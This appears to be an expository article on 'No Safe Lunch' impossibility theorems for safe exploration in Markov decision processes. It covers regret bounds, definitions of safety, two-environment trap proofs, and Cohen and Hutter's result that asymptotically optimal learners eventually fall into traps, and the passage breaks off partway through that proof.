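# No Safe Lunch theorems: what can and cannot be guaranteed about safe learning in Markov decision processes

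## Markov decision processes, learning and what counts as safe

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how a program can learn to act well by trial and error. The program takes an action, observes what follows, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behavior. This is a problem when some errors are permanent. For example, a robot helicopter that crashes on its first flight may be unable to fly again and learn from the mistake. No Safe Lunch theorems are impossibility results showing that a learner that starts with no knowledge of its environment has no guarantee of avoiding irreversible harm, because the first dangerous action may look exactly like a safe one. A guarantee requires assumptions about the environment, and much of the theory of safe reinforcement learning concerns which assumptions are enough and what drawbacks they have.

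The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the rewards. "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that the next state depends on the current state and action but not on anything earlier.

### A three-state example

Take an MDP with a start state, a good state and a bad state. At the start there are two actions, left and right. Left leads to the good state and right to the bad one. Both of these are absorbing, which means that every action taken there leads straight back to the same state. Going left pays a reward of 1, as does every later step in the good state; everything else pays 0. The bad state is a trap: it has no exit, and good performance is no longer possible from inside it. (The good state has no exit either,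 but a learner that only wants reward does not need one.)

A policy assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. The optimal policy here is "go left", which anyone with a full description of the MDP can work out. A learner doesn't have that description. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Boone and Maillard, 2025) defines a learner as a map from histories (the states, actions and rewards so far) to probabilities over the next action. At the first step, the history contains only the starting state.

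The standard measure of how well a learner does is its regret, the reward that an informed optimal policy would have earned minus the reward that the learner earned. Over T steps the usual formula is

T·g − (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T),

where g is the best achievable long-run average reward per step and R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards received. In the example g is 1. A learner that goes left has regret 0 and a learner that goes right has regret T; one that tosses a fair coin has an expected regret of T/2. What matters most is how regret grows. As Boone and Maillard note, play converges to the optimum if and only if regret grows more slowly than T. A loss of 1,000 in total hardly matters after a million steps, whereas a loss of 1 at every step never fades.

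### Exploration and the communicating assumption

A learner has to try an action to find out what it does. *REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2012) quotes Kearns and Singh's well-known statement of the resulting dilemma: with too little exploration, the learner may never find the best behaviour, and with too much, it may not earn a good payoff in reasonable time. The only harm from excess exploration in this statement is delay. It does not account for actions that make further exploration impossible.

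Many algorithms explore through optimism. Some count what has happened after each action, use the counts to work out which MDPs are still plausible, and act as though the most rewarding of these were the true one. Others, such as R-MAX, add a bonus to the reward of every action whose effects are still poorly known. Both methods draw the learner towards unfamiliar actions. Neither action is known at the start of the three-state example, so an optimistic learner is as ready to go right as left.

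This works well if every mistake is temporary, as the theory mostly assumes. An MDP is communicating if from every state some policy leads to every other state. Bartlett and Tewari explain that the class of MDPs has to be restricted because in general the learner might find itself in a state from which the best rewards are out of reach, and then no bound on regret is possible. They work with a slightly larger class, the weakly communicating MDPs, which may also contain states that every policy eventually leaves for good. The three-state example is not even weakly communicating, because it has two absorbing states.

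The word "ergodic" has different meanings in this literature. Bartlett and Tewari call an MDP ergodic only if every policy can get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, use the word for what is here called communicating, as do many other papers on safe exploration.

The regret bounds depend on this assumption through the diameter of the MDP. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, define the diameter D as the smallest number such that, for any two states, some policy gets from one to the other in at most D steps on average. Their algorithm has regret of order D·S·√(A·T) after T steps, up to logarithmic factors, in any MDP with S states, A actions per state and diameter D. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret of lower order than √(D·S·A·T) in general.

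Suppose the good and bad states in the example each had an exit to the start that worked with probability ε at every attempt. Leaving would then take 1/ε attempts on average, and the diameter D would be 1/ε + 1. With ε = 0.001, a learner that took a wrong first step would spend about 1,000 steps getting back to the start, but would then have learned to avoid that step. This delay grows without limit as ε shrinks. In the limiting case, ε = 0, the learner can never undo the mistake, so the bad state is a trap, the diameter is infinite and the upper bound guarantees nothing.

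Later work has sharpened the bounds without dropping the assumption. Boone and Maillard proved a lower bound for communicating MDPs, which implies that any learner with small regret throughout the class must keep returning to inferior regions, roughly log T times in T steps. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) gives a single algorithm that matches the bound to leading order in every communicating MDP. A good learner therefore never finishes exploring, which is harmless in a communicating MDP. Moldovan and Abbeel complain that authors present the assumption as a technicality when it rarely holds in problems of practical interest. They are surely right about physical machines, most of which can break.

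### Four meanings of "safe"

If some mistakes are permanent, the learner needs a safety requirement, and researchers use "safe" for several different requirements. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven mathematical versions. Four meanings matter here.

The strictest safety requirement is that, with probability 1, the learner never enters an unsafe state. A weaker requirement allows a probability of at most δ, a small number chosen beforehand. To be meaningful, δ has to cover the whole run, not each step separately. A learner with an independent risk of one in a thousand at each step has a probability of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, of entering an unsafe state within 1,000 steps. Wachi and colleagues call a requirement that covers the whole run a joint chance constraint.

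The third meaning replaces the probability with an average. In a constrained MDP, actions carry costs as well as rewards, and a policy must keep its expected total cost within a budget. This formulation is among the most popular, largely because it is convenient. Cost has the same mathematical form as reward, so an algorithm can maximise a weighted sum of the two. But policies with the same expected cost can carry very different risks. Suppose each step in an unsafe state costs 1 and a run lasts 100 steps. A policy that always spends exactly one step in an unsafe state has an expected cost of 1. A policy with a 1% chance of falling into a trap at the first step and staying there for all 100 steps also has an expected cost of 1, so a budget of 1 allows both.

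The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states, so a budget of δ on that expected number also keeps the probability at most δ. With a budget of zero, the constrained MDP imposes the strictest requirement, that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is zero.

Under the fourth meaning, from Moldovan and Abbeel, a policy is safe if, when someone recalls the learner at a random moment, a return policy can bring it home with at least a chosen probability δ. Unlike the earlier δ, this one is the chance of success, so a cautious δ is close to 1 rather than 0. For the helicopter, this means it must still be able to land whenever the experiment ends.

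Being able to return is different from avoiding unsafe states. A learner may do damage in an unsafe state and still return. It may also avoid unsafe states but get stuck in what *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) calls a "safe island", a harmless region with no safe way out. The good state in the three-state example is such an island. A strict rule of return to the start would forbid the learner to enter it, even though the rule was meant to keep the learner out of the bad state.

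It is also not always possible to classify an action as safe or unsafe on its own. Moldovan and Abbeel construct an MDP in which two policies begin with the same action in the same state. One policy is safe at level 0.8, and the other ends in an inescapable state with certainty. The safety of the first action therefore depends on what the policy does next.

### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

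Any of these requirements may apply to everything the learner does or only to its final policy. Suppose a learner practises the three-state example in a simulator. It goes right and lands in the bad state, an engineer resets the simulator, and from then on the learner goes left. Its final policy is flawless, even though it entered the bad state while learning. Without the reset, the learner would have been trapped there, because the reset is what gives every state a way back to the start. Outside a simulator, such a reset is often unavailable.

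Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning promises a safe policy only after training. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, observed that this was the aim of much recent work and that safety during training remained an open problem. In the table of algorithms that Wachi and colleagues compiled, DOPE is the only method for expected cost that learns by interacting with the environment and has a guarantee covering the training period. Among the methods that must satisfy the constraint at every step with probability 1, all but one of those listed have such a guarantee, because they assume more.

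Learning from a fixed set of old data avoids the problem only during training, when the learner takes no actions. Someone had to act in the environment to collect the data, and the finished policy still has to be safe when it runs.

### Safe in each environment, safe in every environment

In a second MDP, the actions are swapped, so right leads to the good state and left to the bad one. The learner does not know which of the two MDPs it is in. The pair is essentially an example from *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, where the first action leads either to "heaven", where the reward is always 1, or to "hell", where it is always 0.

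Two statements about this pair sound alike:

- For each environment, there is a policy that is safe in it.
- There is one learner that is safe in every environment.

The first is true, since "go left" is safe in the original and "go right" is safe in the mirror image. The second is false, because the learner must choose its first action before it has observed anything that distinguishes the two. A guarantee for a learner has to be of the second kind. The same learner must be safe in every MDP in an environment class, the set of MDPs that the guarantee covers. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* therefore assumes some prior knowledge, because its analysis rules out any guarantee without it, even for the first step.

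Definitions of safety can have the same problem. Moldovan and Abbeel describe two equally likely MDPs in which a learner can step from the start to a second state. The learner can return in both, but by a different route in each. If safety required only that each MDP contain some return policy, the step would count as safe, even though the learner would not know which route to take. Their definition therefore requires a single return policy, judged across all the MDPs that the learner considers possible.

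The second statement becomes true if the learner has one more action, "wait", which keeps it at the start for a reward of 0. Waiting is safe in both environments, so it is a common safe action, meaning one that is safe in every environment of the class still consistent with what the learner has observed. A learner that always waits never enters the bad state, but its regret is T, the same as if it had entered that state immediately, so safety does not guarantee low regret. Without a common safe action, every action available to the learner is unsafe in at least one environment that might be the real one.

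### The no-free-lunch theorem

The name "No Safe Lunch" plays on the no-free-lunch theorem, an older result about prediction. In binary classification, a learner receives a random sample of points labelled 0 or 1 and must predict the labels of further points. If the sample contains at most half as many points as the domain, then for any learner there is a distribution on which some classifier makes no errors but this learner has an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch* (Sutherland, 2024) proves a somewhat more general form. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) formalises the textbook version by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David so that a computer can check it.

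The proof uses 2m equally likely points, each labelled by a fair coin toss, and a learner that sees a sample of m. A new point is missing from the sample with probability at least 1/2, and on a missing point any prediction is wrong half the time. Averaged over all labellings, the expected error is at least 1/4, so at least one labelling gives an expected error of 1/4 or more. Let q be the probability that the error on this labelling exceeds 1/8. Since no error is greater than 1, the expected error is at most q + (1 − q)/8. That can reach 1/4 only if q is at least 1/7.

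The order of the quantifiers is the same as with the two environments. Each distribution has a perfect classifier, but no learner succeeds on all of them. Sutherland warns against reading too much into this, because the world is not uniformly random and some assumptions about it work better than others. Impossibility results about safety should be read with the same caution. They rule out a guarantee over a whole class of environments, but a learner can still do well in the one it meets.

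Supervised learning and learning in an MDP differ in what happens after a mistake. The bad distribution in the no-free-lunch theorem depends on the sample size m, and Sutherland points out that there need not be any single distribution on which a learner fails forever. The unavoidable error shrinks with more data, and for larger samples the lower bound in the same notes falls in proportion to 1/m. Labelled examples also keep arriving whatever the learner predicts, so it can correct a wrong prediction as soon as it sees the true label. In an MDP, the learner sees only the consequences of actions it has taken, and it may have to enter a trap to discover it.

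## Why no learner is safe in every environment

The three-state example, M1, and its mirror image, M2, are enough for a proof. In M1, action a leads to the good state and action b to the trap. In M2, the outcomes are swapped. For now, the learner cannot wait and has to take one of the two actions.

A learner may choose at random, so let p be the probability that its first action is a. It falls into the trap with probability 1 − p in M1 and p in M2. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. A learner that tosses a fair coin falls into the trap with probability 1/2 in both environments, and no learner has a better worst case.

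The proof does not depend on how the learner works. The history before the first action is the same in M1 and M2, so p is the same too. More memory or computing power may change p, but it cannot make p large in M1 and small in M2.

No learner can guarantee zero probability of failure in both environments, or satisfy a chance constraint with δ below 1/2 in both. If each step in the trap has a cost of 1 and a run lasts 100 steps, the expected cost is at least 50 in one of the two environments, so no learner can guarantee staying within a budget below 50. Expected regret over T steps is at least T/2 in one of them, so it does not shrink toward zero as a share of the available reward as T grows.

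Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives the same argument with a slightly different pair of environments. In the first, action a keeps the learner where it is and gives a reward of 1 each time, while b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. The second environment swaps a and b. Kosoy concludes that every algorithm has regret proportional to time in at least one of the two. The learner can identify its environment from the first reward, but by then it has already made the only decision that this information could have improved.

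Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action might lead to paradise or to disaster, so the learner can neither ignore it nor risk trying it. The earlier *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* used heaven and hell to show that no single policy can earn nearly as much in every environment as the best policy for that environment. This remains possible in what the same work calls passive environments, such as sequence prediction, where the learner's outputs don't affect what comes next.

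### More actions and more choices

Now suppose there are k actions and k environments, with a different action being the only safe one in each environment. The learner's probabilities of taking each action add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/k. In the environment where the least likely action is the safe one, the learner fails with probability at least 1 − 1/k, which is 90% for ten actions.

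Even when dangerous actions are rare, no learner is safe in every environment. Suppose that m of the k actions are safe, and that any set of m actions could be the safe ones. Each action is then safe in a fraction m/k of the possible environments, so every learner's chance of survival, averaged over these environments, is m/k. Its chance in the worst environment can be no higher than this average. If nine out of ten actions are safe, every learner has at least a 10% chance of failing in some environment.

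*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* has a second example that helps show how much of this damage comes from the trap. One of N outputs is correct and earns a reward of 1 every time, and all the others earn 0. Whatever order the learner tries them in, in some environment the correct output comes last, so the learner makes N − 1 errors. With a million outputs the search is very long, but it ends, and from then on the learner earns the full reward. If every wrong output led to a trap instead, the search would stop at the first error, and in the worst environment the learner would have at most one chance in a million of finding the correct output.

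Danger also accumulates over time. Suppose a learner faces ten two-way choices in a row, each with one safe action and one trap, and the class contains an environment for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of safe actions. While the learner survives, it observes only that it has survived, which gives no information about the remaining choices. It survives in a given environment only by taking the ten actions that are safe there. The survival probabilities in the 1,024 environments are therefore the probabilities of 1,024 different action sequences under the same rule, and they add up to 1. The learner's survival probability is therefore at most 1/1,024 in at least one environment.

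This works only if each choice is new, so that the learner's earlier experience doesn't help with it. If the learner met the same choice ten times, it could repeat whatever it did the first time, and its worst-case chance of survival would stay at 1/2.

For the same reason, the result also holds for experienced learners. Suppose a learner has acted safely for a million steps and must now choose between two actions it has never tried. If M1 and M2 are identical in everything the learner has seen and differ only in these two actions, the same proof applies, with the long history in place of the empty one. A long safety record is evidence about the next action only if something connects that action to the earlier ones. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* relies on such a connection, since its learner finds out about a risky action by trying an analogous one where it is safe to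 do so.

### Warning signs

So far the learner has had no evidence about which environment it is in. In practice it often has some, such as a label, a strange noise or a sensor reading. Let P₁(x) be the probability of observing x in M1 before the first action, and P₂(x) the probability of observing it in M2. The relevant measure is the total variation distance, TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₁ and P₂ assign to any one event. It is 0 if the observations have the same distribution in both environments and 1 if no observation can occur in both.

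If the two environments count equally, the learner's average probability of failure is at least

(1 − TV)/2.

To see why, let q(x) be the probability that the learner takes a after observing x. It fails in M1 if it takes b and in M2 if it takes a, so the observation x contributes

½·[P₁(x)·(1 − q(x)) + P₂(x)·q(x)]

to the average. The bracket is a weighted mean of P₁(x) and P₂(x), and so cannot be less than the smaller of the two. Adding up the smaller values over all x gives 1 − TV, which yields the bound. The worse of the two environments is at least as bad as the average. With TV = 0 the bound is 1/2 again.

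Suppose a lamp indicates which action is safe, green for a and red for b, and is right 90% of the time in either environment. The probability of green is 0.9 in M1 and 0.1 in M2, so TV is 0.8 and the bound is 10%. A learner that follows the lamp fails with exactly this probability, so no learner can guarantee a lower failure probability in both environments. If it then faces ten new choices, each with its own independent lamp, it survives all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

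More evidence about the same choice reduces the risk. With three independent lamps, a learner that follows the majority fails only if at least two are wrong, which has probability 3·0.1²·0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. Adding more lamps lowers the risk quickly but never to zero, because every pattern of lamps remains possible in both environments. The calculation depends heavily on independence. If all three lamps run off one faulty sensor, the risk is 10% again. Collecting more evidence also takes time, so the learner needs something safe to do in the meantime.

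### The price of doing nothing

An obvious objection is that a learner in doubt should do nothing. To allow for this, we can restore the waiting action, which is safe in both M1 and M2 but gives no reward, and assume that it gives no information either.

If a learner's failure probability is at most ε in both M1 and M2, it earns at most a fraction ε of the optimal reward in each. Let α be the probability that the learner eventually stops waiting and takes a, and β the probability that it eventually stops waiting and takes b. Waiting gives the same observations in both environments, so α and β are the same in both. The learner fails with probability at least α in M2 and at least β in M1, so both α and β are at most ε. But it earns a reward in M1 only if it takes a, and in M2 only if it takes b, so its probability of earning any reward is at most ε in each environment.

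If ε = 1% and the optimal reward is 1,000, the learner can expect a reward of at most 10. Each additional percentage point of the optimal reward requires accepting another percentage point of risk.

A learner can get more reward for the same risk if it sees a sign of which environment it is in. Suppose it sees the 90% lamp once and may wait afterwards. Each colour is at most nine times as likely in one environment as in the other. So if the learner takes a with probability at most ε in M2, where a is fatal, it can take a with probability at most 9ε in M1, where a is right. With a 1% risk, it can therefore get up to 9% of the optimal reward. It reaches this limit by following the lamp with probability 1/10 and otherwise waiting forever. No learner with the same information and the same limit on risk does better in both environments.

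Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, prove a similar limit in a different model, without traps. In each round the learner receives an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits by running an existing policy. The reward for committing is at most 1 and has no lower bound. The learner knows that the policy works on familiar inputs, and that the reward for committing changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs. It can therefore infer less about inputs that are farther from the familiar ones.

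Suppose a run has T rounds and all the inputs lie at distance T from the familiar one. Liaw and Plaut compare two possible reward functions. Under the first, committing always earns 1. Under the second, it earns 1 minus L times the distance, which at distance T is a loss of LT − 1. Both functions give the same reward on the familiar input, and abstaining reveals nothing about which is correct, so the learner must decide whether to commit without knowing which one it faces. If it ever commits, its regret under the second function is at least LT − 1. If it never commits, its regret under the first is T, the reward it has passed up. When the two functions are equally likely, its expected regret is therefore at least the smaller of (LT − 1)/2 and T/2, both of which grow linearly with T.

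In this model, a learner that tries actions straight away can do far worse than one that always abstains. Liaw and Plaut show that if the inputs are spread so widely that their average distance from the familiar one is infinite, then for some reward function any algorithm that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret. Many standard algorithms do commit in the first round, because they start by trying every action once.

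The resemblance to M1 and M2 is limited, as Liaw and Plaut point out. In their model, a loss is irreparable only for a fixed number of rounds, and any given loss stops mattering over a long enough run. A trap is worse because the loss it causes grows with the length of the run.

Both models also assume that doing nothing is safe. This is an assumption about the environment, and it is often false. For example, a car that stops whenever it is unsure will eventually stop in the fast lane of a motorway. When waiting is dangerous in some of the possible environments, the learner faces the first version of the problem again, with waiting as one more available action.

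### When zero risk is possible

The examples suggest that safety depends on whether the learner has a common safe action. This condition can be made exact for a finite class of deterministic environments with the same states and actions. In a deterministic environment, each action in a given state always has the same result. The learner has a full description of every environment in the class, including which states are unsafe, but does not know which one it is in.

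As the learner acts, it can rule out every environment that would have produced different observations. Its situation at any moment is then its current state s and the set C of remaining environments. The rest of its history doesn't affect safety, because what can happen next depends only on s and on which member of C is real.

The following procedure finds the situations from which the learner can stay safe for certain. It starts with a list of all pairs (s, C) in which the state s is safe in every environment in the set C. It then deletes every pair for which no single action works, where an action works if, in every environment in C, it leads to a pair that is still on the list. The new pair consists of the new state and the environments in C that agree with what the learner has just observed. Deleting some pairs may leave others without a working action, so the procedure repeats this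 step until it deletes no more pairs. A learner with zero risk in every environment of the class exists if and only if the starting pair is still on the list.

In every pair that remains, the learner has an action that takes it to another remaining pair, whichever environment is real, so it can stay within the remaining pairs forever. Conversely, suppose the learner is in a pair that was removed in the first round. Every action then leads to an unsafe state in at least one member of C. Choosing at random does not help, since any action taken with positive probability brings a positive probability of failure in at least one member of C. The learner would also have reached this pair with the same probability in every member of C, because they all agree with its history. Every action in a pair removed in the second round leads, in at least one member of C, to an unsafe state or to a pair removed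 in the first round, and the same reasoning applies to later rounds.

A common safe action must exist at the start and after every observation that may follow. An example with three environments shows why the second requirement matters. The learner is in a hallway and must open one of three doors. A safe door leads to a harmless room, where the learner stays, and an unsafe door leads to a trap.

| | Door A | Door B | Door C |
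|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | safe | safe | trap |
| Environment 2 | trap | safe | safe |
| Environment 3 | safe | trap | safe |

Any two of these environments share a safe door. For example, door B is safe in both environments 1 and 2. But no door is safe in all three, so no learner can have zero risk in every one. Each door is a trap in exactly one environment, so the learner's three failure probabilities add up to 1 and the largest is at least 1/3.

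Zero risk becomes possible if we add a harmless button to the hallway that turns a lamp red in environment 1 and green in environments 2 and 3. The learner presses the button, then opens door A if the lamp is red and door C if it is green. Safety here requires less knowledge than identifying the environment, because a learner that sees green never finds out whether it is in environment 2 or 3, but door C is safe in both.

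Finally, suppose that pressing the button also locks door C. Someone who knew the environment could still press it safely, since each environment has a safe door that stays unlocked: A or B in environment 1, B in environment 2 and A in environment 3. But pressing is a mistake for the learner, because after a green lamp it has only doors A and B to choose from, and each is a trap in one of the two environments still possible. An action can be safe in each environment and still not be a common safe action, because the safe ways to continue differ and the learner cannot tell which one it needs. The return routes in Moldovan and Abbeel's example have the same problem.

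Kosoy's algorithm uses the closest published condition to this one. Its learner has a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both an environment and how an advisor would act in it. Kosoy assumes that the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value. The learner takes an action of its own choice only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. Otherwise, it lets the advisor choose.

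The exact condition quickly becomes impractical to check as the class of environments grows. A class of 20 environments has 2²⁰ − 1 non-empty subsets, so there may be more than a million pairs to check for every state. Randomness adds a different difficulty, because observing a result that has some probability in every environment makes some environments less plausible but never rules one out, just as no pattern of lamps could rule out M1 or M2. Kosoy's learner discards a hypothesis once its probability falls below a threshold. This keeps the list short but carries a small chance of discarding the true hypothesis, so the resulting guarantee bounds regret without ensuring zero risk.

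Under this condition, adding an environment to the class can only remove actions that are safe across the whole class. A very large class leaves the learner with no safe action except perhaps waiting. A small class leaves it more freedom, but the guarantee does not hold if the real environment is not in the class.

### Does the worst case matter?

The usual objection to results of this kind is that the real world is not adversarial. *what are the no free lunch theorems*, a page on the forum LessWrong, applies this objection to the classical theorem about prediction. It argues that the universe has structure, which people have long exploited in their research and artificial systems can exploit too. An AI system could outdo people without the sort of generality that the theorem forbids. The same page relays a suggestion by the alignment researcher David Dalrymple that worst-case assumptions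 make the problem both trivial and impractical, so an interesting solution requires further constraints.

This objection to the classical theorem seems right, since most of the labellings the theorem ranges over are noise. M1 and M2 are harder to dismiss, because neither is noisy or strange. Each has three states and can be described in a sentence. For example, a chemical tank might have two unmarked valves, one that drains it and one that releases a poisonous gas. A learner could not tell which is which from physics, chemistry or common sense, unless it also knew how plumbers usually arrange such valves. The impossibility requires only two plausible environments that agree on everything observed so far and differ in what one irreversible action does.

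The objection therefore succeeds only if the structure of the world lets the learner tell the two valves apart, makes the mistake reversible, or provides something else to do. People manage to work in chemical plants, but they start with labels, manuals, training and colleagues. Kosoy similarly defends assuming prior knowledge by arguing that, for any task a person can do, the knowledge needed to avoid the traps already exists, and the difficulty is in transferring it to the algorithm. Someone can write it down as a formal specification or take part while the algorithm learns. Kosoy prefers the second, since much human knowledge is complex, partly intuitive and hard to formalise.

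A safety guarantee can be useful without holding in every conceivable environment. We can reasonably treat a learning algorithm as a general recipe that requires a model of the environment, and judge it relative to that model. "Safe in every environment of this class" is then a good guarantee, but applying it to the real environment requires assuming that the class contains that environment. People can examine and test this assumption, unlike a bare claim that the world is benign. They can also assign probabilities to the environments. If M1 is 99 times as likely as M2, a learner that takes action a fails with an average probability of 1%, though it still fails for certain in M2.

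Another way to avoid the impossibility is to change how the learner is scored. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* proposes to follow the learner along its own history and count its wrong decisions. A first step into hell then counts as one error rather than as the loss of all future reward. The argument is that a learner should not be blamed too much for a single wrong decision that it had too little information to get right. Plaut and colleagues point out that once the learner is in hell, all its actions are equally bad, so whatever it does there counts as optimal and the learner counts as a success. This may be a fair way to judge the learner's reasoning, but a learner driving a car could meet the standard and still harm its passengers.

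Pareto optimality is a weaker standard, sometimes so weak that every learner meets it. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in one. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* states a theorem that AIXI, an idealised learner that considers all computable environments, has this property. But when the only environments are M1 and M2, without the waiting action, every learner has it. A learner that earns a fraction p of the available reward in M1 earns 1 − p in M2, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other. Always taking a, always taking b and tossing a coin are therefore all Pareto optimal. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* treats the property only as a necessary condition for optimality.

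### How far the result reaches

As with the no-free-lunch theorem, a learner with no guarantee over a whole class of environments may still be safe in the one it meets. For example, a learner that always takes action a is perfectly safe in M1.

The result also depends little on the learner's intelligence. A more capable learner may learn more from the same warning signs, since it can notice that a lamp is informative where a simpler one would ignore it. The bound of (1 − TV)/2 still limits how well it can do, because TV measures the information in the signs regardless of the learner. Greater capability does not make the bound worse either. The two-environment proof therefore does not show that powerful AI systems cannot be made safe at all. That conclusion would need further premises about the systems' goals or about what their designers can find out.

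In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) study a game in which an AI gives public advice that both an attacker and a defender can read. They find a fundamental trade-off in giving public advice that helps the defender. This resembles the exchange of safety for usefulness above, but it arises because the attacker can use the advice too. M1 and M2 contain no adversary, and the difficulty there is that the learner has to act before it knows enough.

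The proof for M1 and M2 also shows how safe learning can be possible, since every positive result has to make one of its steps fail. Plaut and colleagues sort the known approaches by whether they assume that all errors are recoverable, that the learner starts with enough prior knowledge, or that it can get outside help. If errors are recoverable, the learner can leave the trap, and the wrong action loses only time. Prior knowledge may rule out M1 or M2 before the first action, or provide a third action that is safe in both. A mentor, who gives outside help, is a warning sign in the sense used above. If the mentor knows which environment is real and always answers correctly, the answers in M1 and M2 always differ, so TV is 1 and the lower bound on failure falls to zero.

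## Why learners that must become optimal run into disaster

A learner with a safe waiting action can avoid every trap by always waiting. Its designers usually want it to do more, and a natural requirement is that it eventually act as well as possible in whatever environment it meets. This requirement has no deadline and allows any number of early mistakes. Even so, Cohen and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that in a dangerous environment, a learner that meets it ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

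### Asymptotic optimality

The demand has two precise versions, both from Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. They rely on the value of a policy, which is the reward the learner can expect from now on, with later rewards counting for less. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. With a discount factor γ, the value at step t is the expectation of

(1 − γ)·(rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …),

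which also lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, the next reward makes up 10% of the total weight, and everything more than 50 steps ahead makes up about 0.5%.

A learner is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the gap between the best value achievable from its current position and the value of its own policy shrinks to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over all steps so far shrinks to zero, which permits infinitely many serious mistakes as long as they become rare. For example, suppose one action gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and another with probability 1/3. Strong optimality requires the learner's probability of choosing the better action at each step to approach 1, while weak optimality only requires the share of steps on which it has chosen that action to approach 1.

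The words "from the learner's current position" make both versions lenient. Since every policy is equally good inside a trap, a learner that always takes action a is asymptotically optimal in both M1 and M2. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge the problem and consider it unavoidable for learning in environments with traps. Regret does count the loss from entering a trap, so asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than regret that grows more slowly than T. Researchers already knew that algorithms built for low regret in communicating MDPs fall into traps in environments that have them. As Cohen and Hutter point out, it is more surprising that the weaker requirement also leads learners into traps.

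### A button that kills or pays

Two small MDPs show why. In both, the learner starts in a state where it can either wait, which gives a reward of 1/2 per step, or press a button. In the fatal MDP, pressing leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever. In the jackpot MDP, pressing gives a reward of 1 immediately and at every later step.

Let q be the probability that the learner never presses the button in the fatal MDP. The two MDPs look identical until the first press, so q is the same in the jackpot MDP. A learner that never presses there keeps earning 1/2 when it could earn 1, so its gap settles at 1/2. This holds even if the learner chooses at random, because in almost every history without a press, the chance of a press in the near future shrinks to zero. Asymptotic optimality in the jackpot MDP therefore requires q to be 0, which means that the learner eventually presses the button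 in the fatal MDP with probability 1.

Unlike in M1 and M2, which had no common safe action, the learner here can safely wait. It presses only because it must become optimal. Disaster is certain in the fatal MDP, but the learner could wait a billion steps first, so the argument gives no lower bound on the risk in a run of fixed length.

### The theorem

Cohen and Hutter prove a general result for the class of all computable environments. In these environments, the probabilities of the next observation and reward may depend on the whole history, as long as a computer program can calculate them. The class contains every finite MDP with computable probabilities, as well as environments that hide part of their state, change their rules over time or never return to the same state. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) gives the example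 of a chatbot, since a conversation never returns to an earlier state. Lattimore and Hutter justify the choice of class with the hypothesis that the universe is computable, perhaps with random noise added.

The theorem's one assumption about the true environment, which Cohen and Hutter call No Heaven, is that no sequence of actions has a value approaching 1, meaning near-maximal rewards forever. A learner already receiving such rewards could safely stop exploring because it would have nothing to gain. The assumption still allows maximal rewards infinitely often, provided that they don't take up nearly all of the period that matters for the value. It doesn't apply to the other environments in the class, some of which do allow near-maximal rewards forever.

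Under this assumption, if the learner is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class, then any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event stays accessible if there are a computable policy, a number of steps k and a probability ε > 0, all fixed, such that some recognisable situation recurs forever in which following the policy for k steps would cause the event with probability at least ε. Otherwise, the event has become inaccessible.

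The title of the paper comes from applying the theorem to the event "the learner gets destroyed". Cohen and Hutter leave "destroyed" undefined because the theorem holds for any event. They suggest it could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that future observations and rewards no longer depend on what the learner does. "Incapacitated" means that destruction has become inaccessible, so the learner no longer has any recurring, recognisable opportunity to destroy itself.

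The second term is broader than it sounds, because a perfectly healthy learner counts as incapacitated from the start if nothing in its environment can destroy it. Cohen and Hutter concede that destruction may become inaccessible for reasons that have little to do with real incapacity. The theorem therefore implies a real danger only where destruction remains possible, as it does for most machines. There, the learner cannot count as incapacitated, so it is destroyed with probability 1.

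The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal learners. Either the event happens or it stops being regularly accessible, where "regularly" means in at least some fixed fraction of all steps. Such a learner might therefore survive a danger that it meets less and less often.

### The proof

Suppose the situation is standing at a control panel, which the learner does infinitely often, and the recipe is holding down the red lever for m steps. The main step, which Cohen and Hutter call the Try Everything Lemma, is that the learner must carry out the whole recipe infinitely often.

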